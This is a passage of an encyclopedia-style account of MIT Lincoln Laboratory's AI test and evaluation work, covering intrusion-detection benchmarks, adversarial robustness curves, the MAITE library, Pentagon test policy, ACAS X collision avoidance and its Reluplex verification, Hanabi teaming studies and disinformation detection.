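John McHugh's *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (2000) contains the most detailed criticism, mainly of the 1998 evaluation. McHugh called the evaluation the only large-scale attempt at an objective comparison he knew of, but found no evidence that detectors would raise false alarms on artificial traffic as they would on real traffic. Real networks carry much odd but harmless data, such as storms of packets from badly written software, and the simulation apparently left it out. The mix of attacks was also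 unrealistic. The 1998 data held 114 attempts by ordinary users to gain full control of a machine and only 64 probes, although probes were by far the most common hostile activity on real networks.

McHugh also found that the simulated base had very little traffic. On four days he checked, it averaged between 9 and 51 kilobits per second, while one university building with about 100 workstations averaged 500. The number of false alarms a day depends on how much traffic a detector examines. The 1999 background traffic came to 411 megabytes a day, or about 38 kilobits per second. If false alarms rise in proportion to traffic, a detector that raised 10 a day at Eyrie would raise about 260 on a link carrying one megabit per second. Lippmann and colleagues considered it too expensive to have analysts handle hundreds a day.

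McHugh preferred to report false alarms as a percentage of a detector's decisions, which does not depend on traffic volume. The tester must then know what counts as a decision, since one detector may judge single packets and another whole sessions. An analyst planning a shift still needs the number of alarms per day, which is useful only if the tester also reports the traffic rate.

Lippmann and colleagues conceded several of these points in their account of the 1999 evaluation, though they do not seem to have published a separate rebuttal to McHugh. They wrote that light, steady traffic might explain the low false-alarm rates, and they planned to check those rates on live networks. They defended the simulation by saying its traffic resembled what they had measured at a small Air Force base and kept the files small enough to share. For 1999 they had added training data without attacks, so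 that detectors could learn what normal traffic looked like.

Researchers kept using the recordings because they had few public alternatives. The organizers of a 1999 data-mining contest turned the 1998 network data into the KDD Cup '99 dataset, which became a popular benchmark. KDnuggets (2007) warned against using it, citing a 2003 discovery by Matthew Mahoney and Philip Chan. They had found that attack packets carried a value of 126 or 253 in the field that limits how far a packet can travel, while nearly all harmless packets carried 127 or 254. A detector could separate the two using this artifact of the simulation, so a high score would not show that it could find intruders elsewhere.

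### Average and worst-case changes

Even a representative test set does not show how a model will respond when its inputs change slightly. Brown and colleagues ask evaluators to draw robustness curves, which plot a model's performance against the size of the change made to its inputs. The researchers prefer a model whose performance falls slowly as the changes grow, even if it makes a few more errors on unchanged data.

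Soklaski, Goodwin and colleagues (2022), in *Tools and Practices for Responsible AI Engineering*, show how finding the most damaging change differs from ordinary training. Training solves

min over θ of E[L(f_θ(x), y)]

where f_θ is the model, θ its parameters, x an input and y the correct output. L is the loss, a number that gets larger as the model's output gets worse, and E is the average over the data. The data stay fixed while training adjusts the parameters. A worst-case test keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the input:

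max over δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, of L(f_θ(x + δ), y)

Here δ is the adversarial perturbation and ε is the largest size allowed. For an image, size often means the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Developers can also combine the two problems to train a more robust model. They find a damaging change for each training input and then adjust the parameters to reduce the loss it causes.

A linear classifier shows how much the direction of a change matters. Suppose it multiplies an image's 10,000 inputs by a vector of weights, w, adds a constant, and answers "yes" if the total, called the score, is positive. The norm (length) of w is 5, and one image has a score of 1. Adding δ to the image changes the score by w·δ. The worst δ points directly against w and lowers the score by 5 times the length of δ, so the answer flips just beyond a length of 0.2 (5 × 0.2 = 1). Spread over 10,000 inputs,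 a δ of that length typically changes each one by only 0.002.

A random change is almost at right angles to w, so most of it has no effect on the score. It typically shifts the score by 5/√10,000 = 0.05 times its size. The typical shift is therefore 0.01 at size 0.2 and reaches 1 only at a size of about 20. Even then, only about one random change in six flips the answer, because half raise the score and most of the others lower it by less than 1.

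An evaluator who tested this classifier only with random noise would think it safe even when the noise was a hundred times as large as the perturbation an attacker needs. Testing only the worst case would make it look too fragile for a job in which ordinary sensor noise is the main danger. Brown and colleagues therefore recommend using both curves, even where an attack is unlikely, because the worst-case curve can expose weaknesses that random tests miss.

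Neural networks usually have no simple formula for the worst change to an input, so software searches for it by repeatedly moving the input in the direction that raises the loss and pulling it back whenever the change exceeds the size limit. Brown and colleagues treat the resulting curve as a lower bound on performance, which is correct only if the search finds the worst change. A poor search makes a model look more robust than it is. Ruling out every harmful change within a limit requires formal verification, which researchers have applied to collision-avoidance networks.

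A small change to the numbers may also not correspond to anything in the physical world. A tester can easily add noise to a speech recording, but having someone repeat the phrase in a louder room is a better test of the whole system. Brown and colleagues recommend testing physical changes where possible.

For distribution shift, the horizontal axis shows the distance between whole datasets. Evaluators can calculate this distance with a statistical measure such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or with one that experts devise. They may accept lower accuracy on data that differ greatly from the training set. Evaluators have to think of a new sensor or threat before they can test for it, so the curve cannot cover changes that nobody imagined.

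### Software for running the tests

The Responsible AI Toolbox searches for harmful changes using the same kind of code that developers use to train models in PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library. Its companion, hydra-zen, lets a tester launch many runs at once and saves the full settings of each so that others can repeat them. Soklaski and colleagues demonstrated both tools on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They compared a standard model with one trained to resist attack, at five limits on the size of the changes, from 0 to 2, and plotted the results as robustness curves.

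The toolbox can also generate images that give a rough idea of what a model associates with an object. Soklaski and colleagues started with images of noise and adjusted them until a model recognized a chosen object, such as a burrito.

Mistakes in test software could make a bad model look good, but complicated calculations may have no known right answer to check against. Soklaski and colleagues instead check that the software follows general rules. For example, pulling an oversized change back within its limit twice must give the same result as doing it once. A program generates many varied inputs and looks for one where the rule fails.

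A related project, ASERT, works on the system around a model. The laboratory's *AI Systems Engineering and Reliability Technologies* describes how researchers combine classifiers, detectors and people so that one can make up for another's weaknesses. The researchers also try to make a model's confidence scores more reliable, which helps users decide when to trust an answer. They have used ASERT's toolbox to study models that assess building damage from overhead images.

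Some of this work led to a test library that Lincoln staff were developing with funding from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), as Hamilton, Botkin and colleagues reported in *Technologies for Reliable AI Test and Evaluation* (2024). The library was meant to address the difficulty of using existing test tools together. Their abstract does not name it, but it is almost certainly the one now called MAITE (Modular AI Trustworthy Engineering). The slides in CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities* (2024) list a "jatic toolbox" from MIT with the same purpose (JATIC is the CDAO program that develops shared tools for testing AI). MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Changelog* (2025) dates MAITE's first release under its new name to December 20, 2023.

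Lincoln's MAITE library defines a common form for the main parts of a test: the dataset, the model, the metric and any changes to the inputs. A tool works with MAITE if it provides the expected functions, so its developers don't have to rebuild it around the library. Kitware, another contractor, makes NRTK, a toolkit that simulates conditions such as extreme lighting. NRTK's *Testing & Evaluation Guides with MAITE* shows how to use MAITE to measure a model's performance under those conditions.

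### Influence on Pentagon policy

MAITE is the best-documented case of the laboratory's influence on how the Pentagon tests AI. The CDAO paid for it, included it in a department-wide program and offered it to government testers, and at least one other contractor built on it. This shows that the laboratory influenced the testing tools, but not that it influenced any decision to field or reject a system.

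The effect of the laboratory's advice to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is harder to trace. In 2021 NIST asked for suggestions on a framework for managing AI risks. In *Response to the NIST RFI on an Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, Kratkiewicz, Staheli and colleagues urged that the framework cover a system's whole life, from the decision to use AI to monitoring after deployment. They asked for a range of metrics, a public catalog of AI vulnerabilities and a common interface for test tools. They also recommended that federally funded research and development centers assess new technologies before the government adopts them, which would mean more work for laboratories like their own. The framework NIST published in January 2023 does cover a system's whole life, but NIST consulted many organizations, and others were giving similar advice.

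Laboratory staff have also served on panels of the National Academies, which advise the government on science. The Academies' report *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) examines how the Air Force tests AI systems. These panels issue their findings jointly, so laboratory staff who serve on them can influence the recommendations, but readers can't tell which ones they proposed.

The Pentagon's own material contains similar advice. According to the CDAO slides, testers will almost certainly divide training and test data wrongly the first time, and should save some data for later. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a guidebook on testing during development, covers the CDAO's test frameworks. Much of what Brown and colleagues recommended also appears in these documents, but this does not establish that their report was the source.

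The Pentagon has also been moving from separate tests toward a broader case for trusting a system. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) proposes that each program start from the claim that, within its defined scope, the system will achieve its purpose without unacceptable risk. Developers support the claim with evidence and keep checking it after deployment. That evidence could include a robustness curve, security tests and legal reviews. The proposal came from staff at the CDAO, MITRE and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, not Lincoln.

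Program offices may still not know which of this guidance to apply. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) followed an imaginary AI program through the planning steps of the Pentagon's main process for buying software. The process gave weak or no direction on managing training data, deciding when to retrain a model or handling a decline in its performance. Supplemental documents filled some of the gaps, but each office had to find and interpret them. Their list of policies as of November 2025 still included the department's 2022 responsible-AI strategy and the CDAO's 2023 toolkit for applying it.

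The Pentagon's leaders have cut testing staff and put more weight on speed. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office that oversees operational testing to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, about half its previous size. In August the department moved the CDAO under the under secretary for research and engineering, who is also Lincoln's primary sponsor. In his AI strategy of January 2026, Hegseth judged moving too slowly a greater risk than imperfect alignment and called for AI contracts to allow "any lawful use." The tests that Brown and colleagues recommend are still allowed. But they had warned that evaluators are tempted to take shortcuts when under pressure over cost and schedule, and the smaller oversight office has fewer people to catch those shortcuts.

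### Language models and agents

Lincoln's published tools mostly suit models for tasks with one correct answer for each input. The laboratory's *MAITE (Modular AI Trustworthy Engineering)* describes the MAITE library as a tool for supervised machine learning, in which a model learns from labeled examples. The CDAO's program began with two such tasks, classifying images and finding objects in them.

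The 2021 principles also apply to language models, but they are harder to put into practice. Developers train these models on so much public text that an evaluator may struggle to find a published test that wasn't in the training data. A tester also can't change each word of a prompt by a small numerical amount such as 0.002. The tester can reword the prompt or insert a hostile instruction, but then has to judge whether the meaning has stayed the same. Many questions have several good answers, so there may be no single correct answer y from which to calculate the loss.

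An AI agent is harder to test because its actions affect what it encounters next. If it deletes a file, every later step takes place in a different setting, so a fixed list of inputs cannot cover the task. Kratkiewicz and colleagues had recommended adaptive stress testing, a search for any way to make a system fail, which suits agents better than testing small changes to one input. According to the CDAO slides, generative AI has made it even more important to test the person and the system together.

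Outside the laboratory, Kitware is developing MAGNET, a tool specifically for testing generative models, under a DARPA program. Kitware's *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025) describes MAGNET as a way to generate new text and image benchmarks, including difficult cases from outside a model's usual domain. Newly generated questions are less likely to have appeared in a model's training data, but someone still has to establish that they resemble the work the military wants done.

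## AI systems built for particular tasks and how they performed

Lincoln Laboratory and its partners have spent more than a decade testing ACAS X, which tells pilots how to avoid a midair collision. It is mainly a civil aviation system, but one version is for large unmanned aircraft. Outside researchers have tried to verify that version mathematically.

### How ACAS X chooses an advisory

In the 1970s, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) brought the laboratory into work on collision avoidance that led to the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which large airliners must carry today. TCAS projects both aircraft forward in straight lines. If they would soon pass too close, it tells the pilot to climb or descend, assuming a response after five seconds. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos explained in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2012)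 that real pilots' response times vary much more than this. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after one crew followed TCAS and the other followed a controller's contrary instruction. TCAS also raises many unnecessary alarms, and in some situations more than 80% of its alerts come during normal, safe procedures.

The laboratory's researchers built this uncertainty into ACAS X. They treat an encounter as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of possible situations (states), the advisories available in each, the probability of each next state, and a cost for each undesirable event. A state records the positions and speeds of the two aircraft. A near-collision costs a great deal and an advisory costs a little. Reversing an advisory costs extra, because it confuses pilots. Dynamic programming then finds the cheapest choice in every state by working backward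 from the moment of a possible collision:

J_k(s) = min over a of [c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) J_{k−1}(s′)]

Here J_k(s) is the lowest expected cost from state s with k time steps left, a is an advisory (or none), c is its immediate cost, and P is the probability that state s′ comes next. J_0 is high for a collision and zero for a safe miss.

Suppose a near-collision carries a penalty of 1,000 and an advisory carries a penalty of 10. In one state near the end of an encounter, issuing no advisory leaves a 30% chance of a near-collision, an expected penalty of 300. A climb advisory reduces that chance to 2%, for an expected penalty of 10 + 20 = 30, so climbing is the best choice. One step earlier, the aircraft are equally likely to drift into that state or safely apart, so waiting has an expected penalty of 0.5 × 30 = 15. An immediate climb advisory would leave a 1% chance of a near-collision,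 for an expected penalty of 10 + 10 = 20, so it is better to wait. ACAS X delays some alerts for this reason, which surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years.

The full problem can have 10 million states, but an ordinary desktop computer solved the 2012 version in about 10 minutes, producing a table of about 300 megabytes. Once a second during flight, ACAS X uses its sensors to estimate how likely each state is, weights the stored costs by those probabilities, and picks the advisory with the lowest total. Engineers can improve the system by loading a new table, without rewriting the software.

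Kochenderfer's team compared the two systems on radar recordings and simulated encounters. When aircraft deliberately passed 500 feet apart vertically, ACAS X issued 18,598 alerts and TCAS issued 42,079. On approaches to parallel runways, ACAS X did worse, issuing 10,363 alerts to TCAS's 7,580, because the model behind its table did not include such approaches. The risk of a near-collision with ACAS X was 4.8% of the risk with no system, compared with 9.0% for TCAS. The article gives this reduction in risk relative to TCAS as 47% in one place and 54% in another, but 54% appears to be the share of TCAS's risk that remained.

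More recent figures from The Air Current, an aviation news service, show 65% fewer nuisance alerts than TCAS but only a 20% lower risk of collision. Changes to the table and to the simulated encounters may explain the difference. According to the FAA, only 65% of pilots comply with TCAS instructions to climb and 70% with instructions to descend, so fewer nuisance alerts could improve safety by making pilots more willing to respond.

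Lincoln Laboratory developed ACAS Xa, the version of ACAS X for airliners, with the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, according to Aerospace America.

### Neural networks for unmanned aircraft

ACAS Xu, the version for large unmanned aircraft, can also tell an aircraft to turn, which requires a much bigger table. In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) looked for a way to shrink the table. Michael Owen worked at Lincoln, and the other two were at Stanford, where Kochenderfer had moved.

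The table had seven variables: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles, two speeds, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. It covered 120 million combinations, with a score for each of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Those 600 million scores took up more than 2 gigabytes, even after engineers had thinned the original table by a factor of 180. Older certified aircraft computers could hold perhaps 120 megabytes, and certifying new ones is slow and expensive.

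Julian and colleagues trained a neural network to reproduce the scores. Minimizing squared error gave accurate scores but often the wrong advisory, because the best two scores were frequently close together. They therefore penalized errors more heavily for making the best advisory look worse or another look better. The network then matched 90–94% of the table's turn advisories, compared with 72–74% before. It took up only 2.4 megabytes but ran 50 times slower than the table. To recover the speed, the team replaced it with 45 small networks, each covering one combination of previous advisory and time until vertical separation is lost, so only one has to run for a given state.

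| Outcome in 10 million simulated encounters | Table | 45 networks |
|---|---|---|
| Near-collisions per 10,000 encounters | 1.472 | 1.451 |
| Encounters with an alert | 67.1% | 65.1% |
| Encounters with a reversed advisory | 2.7% | 3.1% |
| Encounters with an interrupted alert | 9.7% | 8.0% |

The networks can outperform the table they were trained on because their scores change smoothly between grid points, while the table uses the score of the nearest point. But the difference in near-collisions is too small to show that the networks are safer, and they reversed advisories more often.

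### What the Reluplex verifier proved

Even 10 million simulations leave gaps between the tested inputs. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) developed a way to check every input in a chosen range at once, and tested it on an early set of the 45 networks. All five researchers were at Stanford, not Lincoln Laboratory.

Each hidden unit in these networks computes max(0, z), so it either passes on a positive number (on) or replaces a negative one with zero (off). Once the on-off states are fixed, checking a rule takes only linear algebra, but a network with 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states. Reluplex searches for an input that breaks the rule and splits the problem into cases by on-off state only when it has to. If it eliminates every case, the rule holds for every input in the range.

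Suppose a network with two units computes y = max(0, x) + max(0, 1 − x), and y must never exceed 1. For x between 0 and 1, neither unit receives a negative number, so y = x + (1 − x) = 1 and the rule holds. If x can be as low as −1, then x = −1 is a counterexample, because the first unit outputs 0 and the second outputs 2, giving y = 2.

For the collision-avoidance networks, the results were mixed:

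- In all 42 networks tested for two rules, Reluplex proved that the network would never declare "clear of conflict" in specified situations with another aircraft directly ahead.
- It proved a rule about distant, slower aircraft for 41 networks and ran out of time on four.
- In 35 networks it found violations of a rule that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-scoring choice when the other aircraft is far away and slower. The researchers later accepted this behavior, because the networks favor repeating their previous advisory.
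- In one network it found a real disagreement with the table when the aircraft had plenty of vertical separation and the previous advisory was a weak left turn. The researchers planned to retrain that network.

The team also tested how small changes to five inputs affected one network's advisory. For three of the inputs, no change of up to 0.1 on the network's input scale altered the advisory. For the other two, a change of 0.05 could alter it, but a change of 0.025 could not. These results are stronger evidence than a robustness curve but not a complete proof, because Reluplex rounded its calculations and its developers could not guarantee that this never affected a result.

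A proof about one advisory also doesn't show that a whole flight is safe. Each turn changes the next input, so a series of reasonable-looking advisories could still end in a collision. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) tested the networks and aircraft motion together, working backward from collisions, and found cases in which the aircraft collided even with perfect sensors, instant turns and an intruder flying straight. The finding applies to the early networks, not to ACAS Xu systems that use the table. A safety case for a real aircraft would also have to cover sensor errors, delayed responses and other aircraft that maneuver.

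Researchers are still extending the method. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) adapts it to convolutional networks, the kind that often process images.

### Progress toward service

Airlines were not yet using ACAS X in mid-2026. Europe had approved ACAS Xa, but nobody had deployed it, according to AIN's *KDCA Crash Places Spotlight on Collision Avoidance* (2026). The FAA has had a standard for the equipment since February 2020, but three years later no manufacturer had applied for certification, according to Maggard's *Collision Avoidance Systems* (2023). US rules require it only on entirely new aircraft designs. A product manager at ACSS, which makes collision-avoidance equipment, therefore expects airliners to adopt it between 2035 and 2040. The company plans to certify ACAS Xu in 2027 and the helicopter version, ACAS Xr, around 2029. The standard for ACAS Xr was still a draft in March 2026, when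 EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-354* invited comments.

Interest in ACAS X grew after an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington on January 29, 2025, killing 67 people. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Wagner, 2026), presented to the National Transportation Safety Board, describes simulations in which ACAS Xa warned the airline crew of traffic eight seconds earlier than TCAS had. ACAS Xa would not have told them to climb or descend, because both systems suppress such instructions below a set height above the ground. Lowering that height to 300 feet reduced the simulated risk of a near-collision by more than 90%. Fitting the helicopter with a prototype of ACAS Xr reduced the simulated risk by more than 50% without any change to the airliner. FlightGlobal reported FAA testimony that the prototype would have warned the helicopter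 crew 73 seconds before impact.

The National Transportation Safety Board wants the FAA to require ACAS X on new airliners and to have existing ones refitted. *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate* (Walsh, 2026) reported that congressional negotiators agreed in November 2026 to require ADS-B In. ADS-B In receives the positions that other aircraft broadcast, and ACAS X uses this data, but ADS-B In does not tell pilots how to avoid those aircraft.

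### Playing Hanabi with an AI partner

Lincoln researchers have used the cooperative card game Hanabi to study how partners on a shared task interpret each other's actions, which a pilot following an ACAS X instruction doesn't have to do. Players see their partners' cards but not their own. They can give a limited number of hints, and how useful a hint is depends on what the partner infers from it. Together they try to build five colored stacks in order, for a maximum score of 25.

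AI agents often learn Hanabi by playing millions of games with copies of themselves, which can lead them to develop conventions that other players don't understand. In *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019), agents that had trained separately scored barely above zero when they played together. Pairs of people on one website averaged 17 points, while the best average for people playing with a rule-based agent was 15, according to *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021).

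In 2021 Ho Chit Siu and colleagues at the laboratory had 29 people play with two AI partners without telling them which was which. SmartBot followed rules based on common human conventions. Other-Play had learned the game by a method that discourages arbitrary private codes, which should have made it a better partner for strangers. The teams' scores showed no statistically significant difference, though with so few participants the experiment could have missed a modest one. The players clearly preferred SmartBot and generally disliked working with Other-Play.

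Siu's team followed this with a larger experiment with 241 people. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) reports that a team's score predicted people's preferences less well than some measures of the agent alone, such as how varied its actions were and how well it played with other AI agents. Developers could use such measures to screen agents before recruiting people to test them. Other researchers are trying to find more consistent ways to measure how people judge their partners. In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026), 94 people played two rounds each with a person, a rule-based agent and a learned agent. The researchers combined the results with two other studies, for a total of 409 participants, to develop questionnaires on how cooperative a partner seems.

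Hanabi resembles military teamwork in that partners have incomplete information and few chances to communicate. People who play it with an agent trained to score highly can find the agent confusing to work with. But the game has fixed rules, nobody is in command and a mistake only loses points. Most players also play only a few games with their AI partner, while a military crew might train with one for months and learn how it behaves. If players dislike an AI partner in Hanabi, that is a reason to test a military system with its intended users, but it does not predict how those users will perform.

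### Tracing influence campaigns

Reconnaissance of Influence Operations is another laboratory project to find accounts that spread disinformation on social media. *Automatic Detection of Influential Actors in Disinformation Networks* (2020) describes a test on 29 million Twitter posts from one million accounts in the 30 days before the 2017 French elections.

The system first groups posts by words that tend to occur together, and analysts choose the groups that look like a campaign's narrative. A classifier then uses each account's behavior, language and content to estimate whether it belongs to an influence operation. Its training labels came partly from accounts that Twitter had publicly linked to such operations. Because there were few of these accounts, the researchers also wrote rules of thumb to label more accounts automatically.

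The last step estimates how much each account contributed to the spread. Counting posts or followers can mislead, since one account may post 100 times to no effect while another starts a wave of reposts with five. The system maps who passes the narrative to whom and estimates

impact of account j = average over all accounts i of [Y_i(with j) − Y_i(without j)]

where Y_i is the number of posts that account i makes about the narrative. Nobody can observe the election without account j, so a statistical model has to fill in the second term. It adjusts for such things as an account's connections, community and language. If many users picked up a story from television at the same time, the model could still give a Twitter account too much credit.

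At one setting, 96% of the accounts the classifier flagged were labeled as part of an operation (its precision), and it found 79% of all the accounts with that label. Precision depends on how common such accounts are. At a different setting, the classifier would miss 8% of operation accounts and wrongly flag 8% of the others. If 1% of a million accounts belonged to an operation, it would find 9,200 of the 10,000 but also flag 79,200 innocent ones, so only about one flag in ten would be right. Narrowing the search to accounts that spread a suspect narrative raises precision. If 3,000 of 10,000 such accounts belonged to an operation, about 83% of the flags would be right. The false positives would probably include real citizens with strong opinions who post much as the operators do.

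The labels are another weakness, because Twitter could list only the operations it had caught, and a classifier trained on them may miss operators who hide better. The researchers supported their findings with press and congressional reports as well as Twitter's data, but the results come from one election on one platform. A campaign in another language, or one whose operators use AI to write varied posts, could look different, and the French results don't measure how the classifier would handle that distribution shift.

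### Radar images, speech and vocal signs of illness

Synthetic aperture radar combines echoes collected along an aircraft's path into a detailed image, even at night or through cloud. In the 1990s the laboratory built a system to recognize vehicles in these images. It first picked out bright spots, then rejected those that looked like natural clutter, and finally compared the rest with stored images of each vehicle from many angles. By 2000 Leslie Novak's team had expanded the classifier from 10 vehicle types to 20. In published research, neural networks have since surpassed the stored-image method, with accuracies above 99% on MSTAR, a public set of images of ten vehicle types. These scores can overstate a classifier's ability to recognize vehicles, because some of the MSTAR vehicles can be identified from the background alone. The laboratory still trains models on radar signatures, now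 using TX-GAIN.

Douglas Reynolds of the laboratory helped establish the use of Gaussian mixture models in speaker recognition. These models describe the range of sounds in a person's voice as a combination of bell curves, and a program identifies a speaker by finding the model that best matches a new recording. In 1995 Reynolds and Richard Rose reported 96.8% accuracy among 49 speakers with five seconds of clean speech, but 80.8% with 15 seconds of telephone speech. Most speaker recognition now uses neural networks. The laboratory entered NIST's 2021 speaker-recognition evaluation jointly with Johns Hopkins University. Its translation research in the 1990s included a Korean–English system that converted each sentence into a structured summary of its meaning and generated the translation from that summary. Large neural models have since replaced this approach.

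The laboratory also looks for signs of illness in the voice. Depression can slow speech and disturb the coordination of the muscles that produce it. James Williamson, Thomas Quatieri and colleagues measured how the resonances of the vocal tract rise and fall together, and combined this with facial movements. They won a 2014 competition to predict people's scores on a 63-point depression questionnaire, with a typical error of about eight points. That error is wider than the questionnaire's "mild" range, so the method was too imprecise for a diagnosis. Laboratory researchers have since used related measurements to study mental fatigue. In 2020, they combined speech with walking patterns to look for mild brain injuries. Fatigue, depression and brain injury can all slow speech, so a practical test would have to tell them apart.
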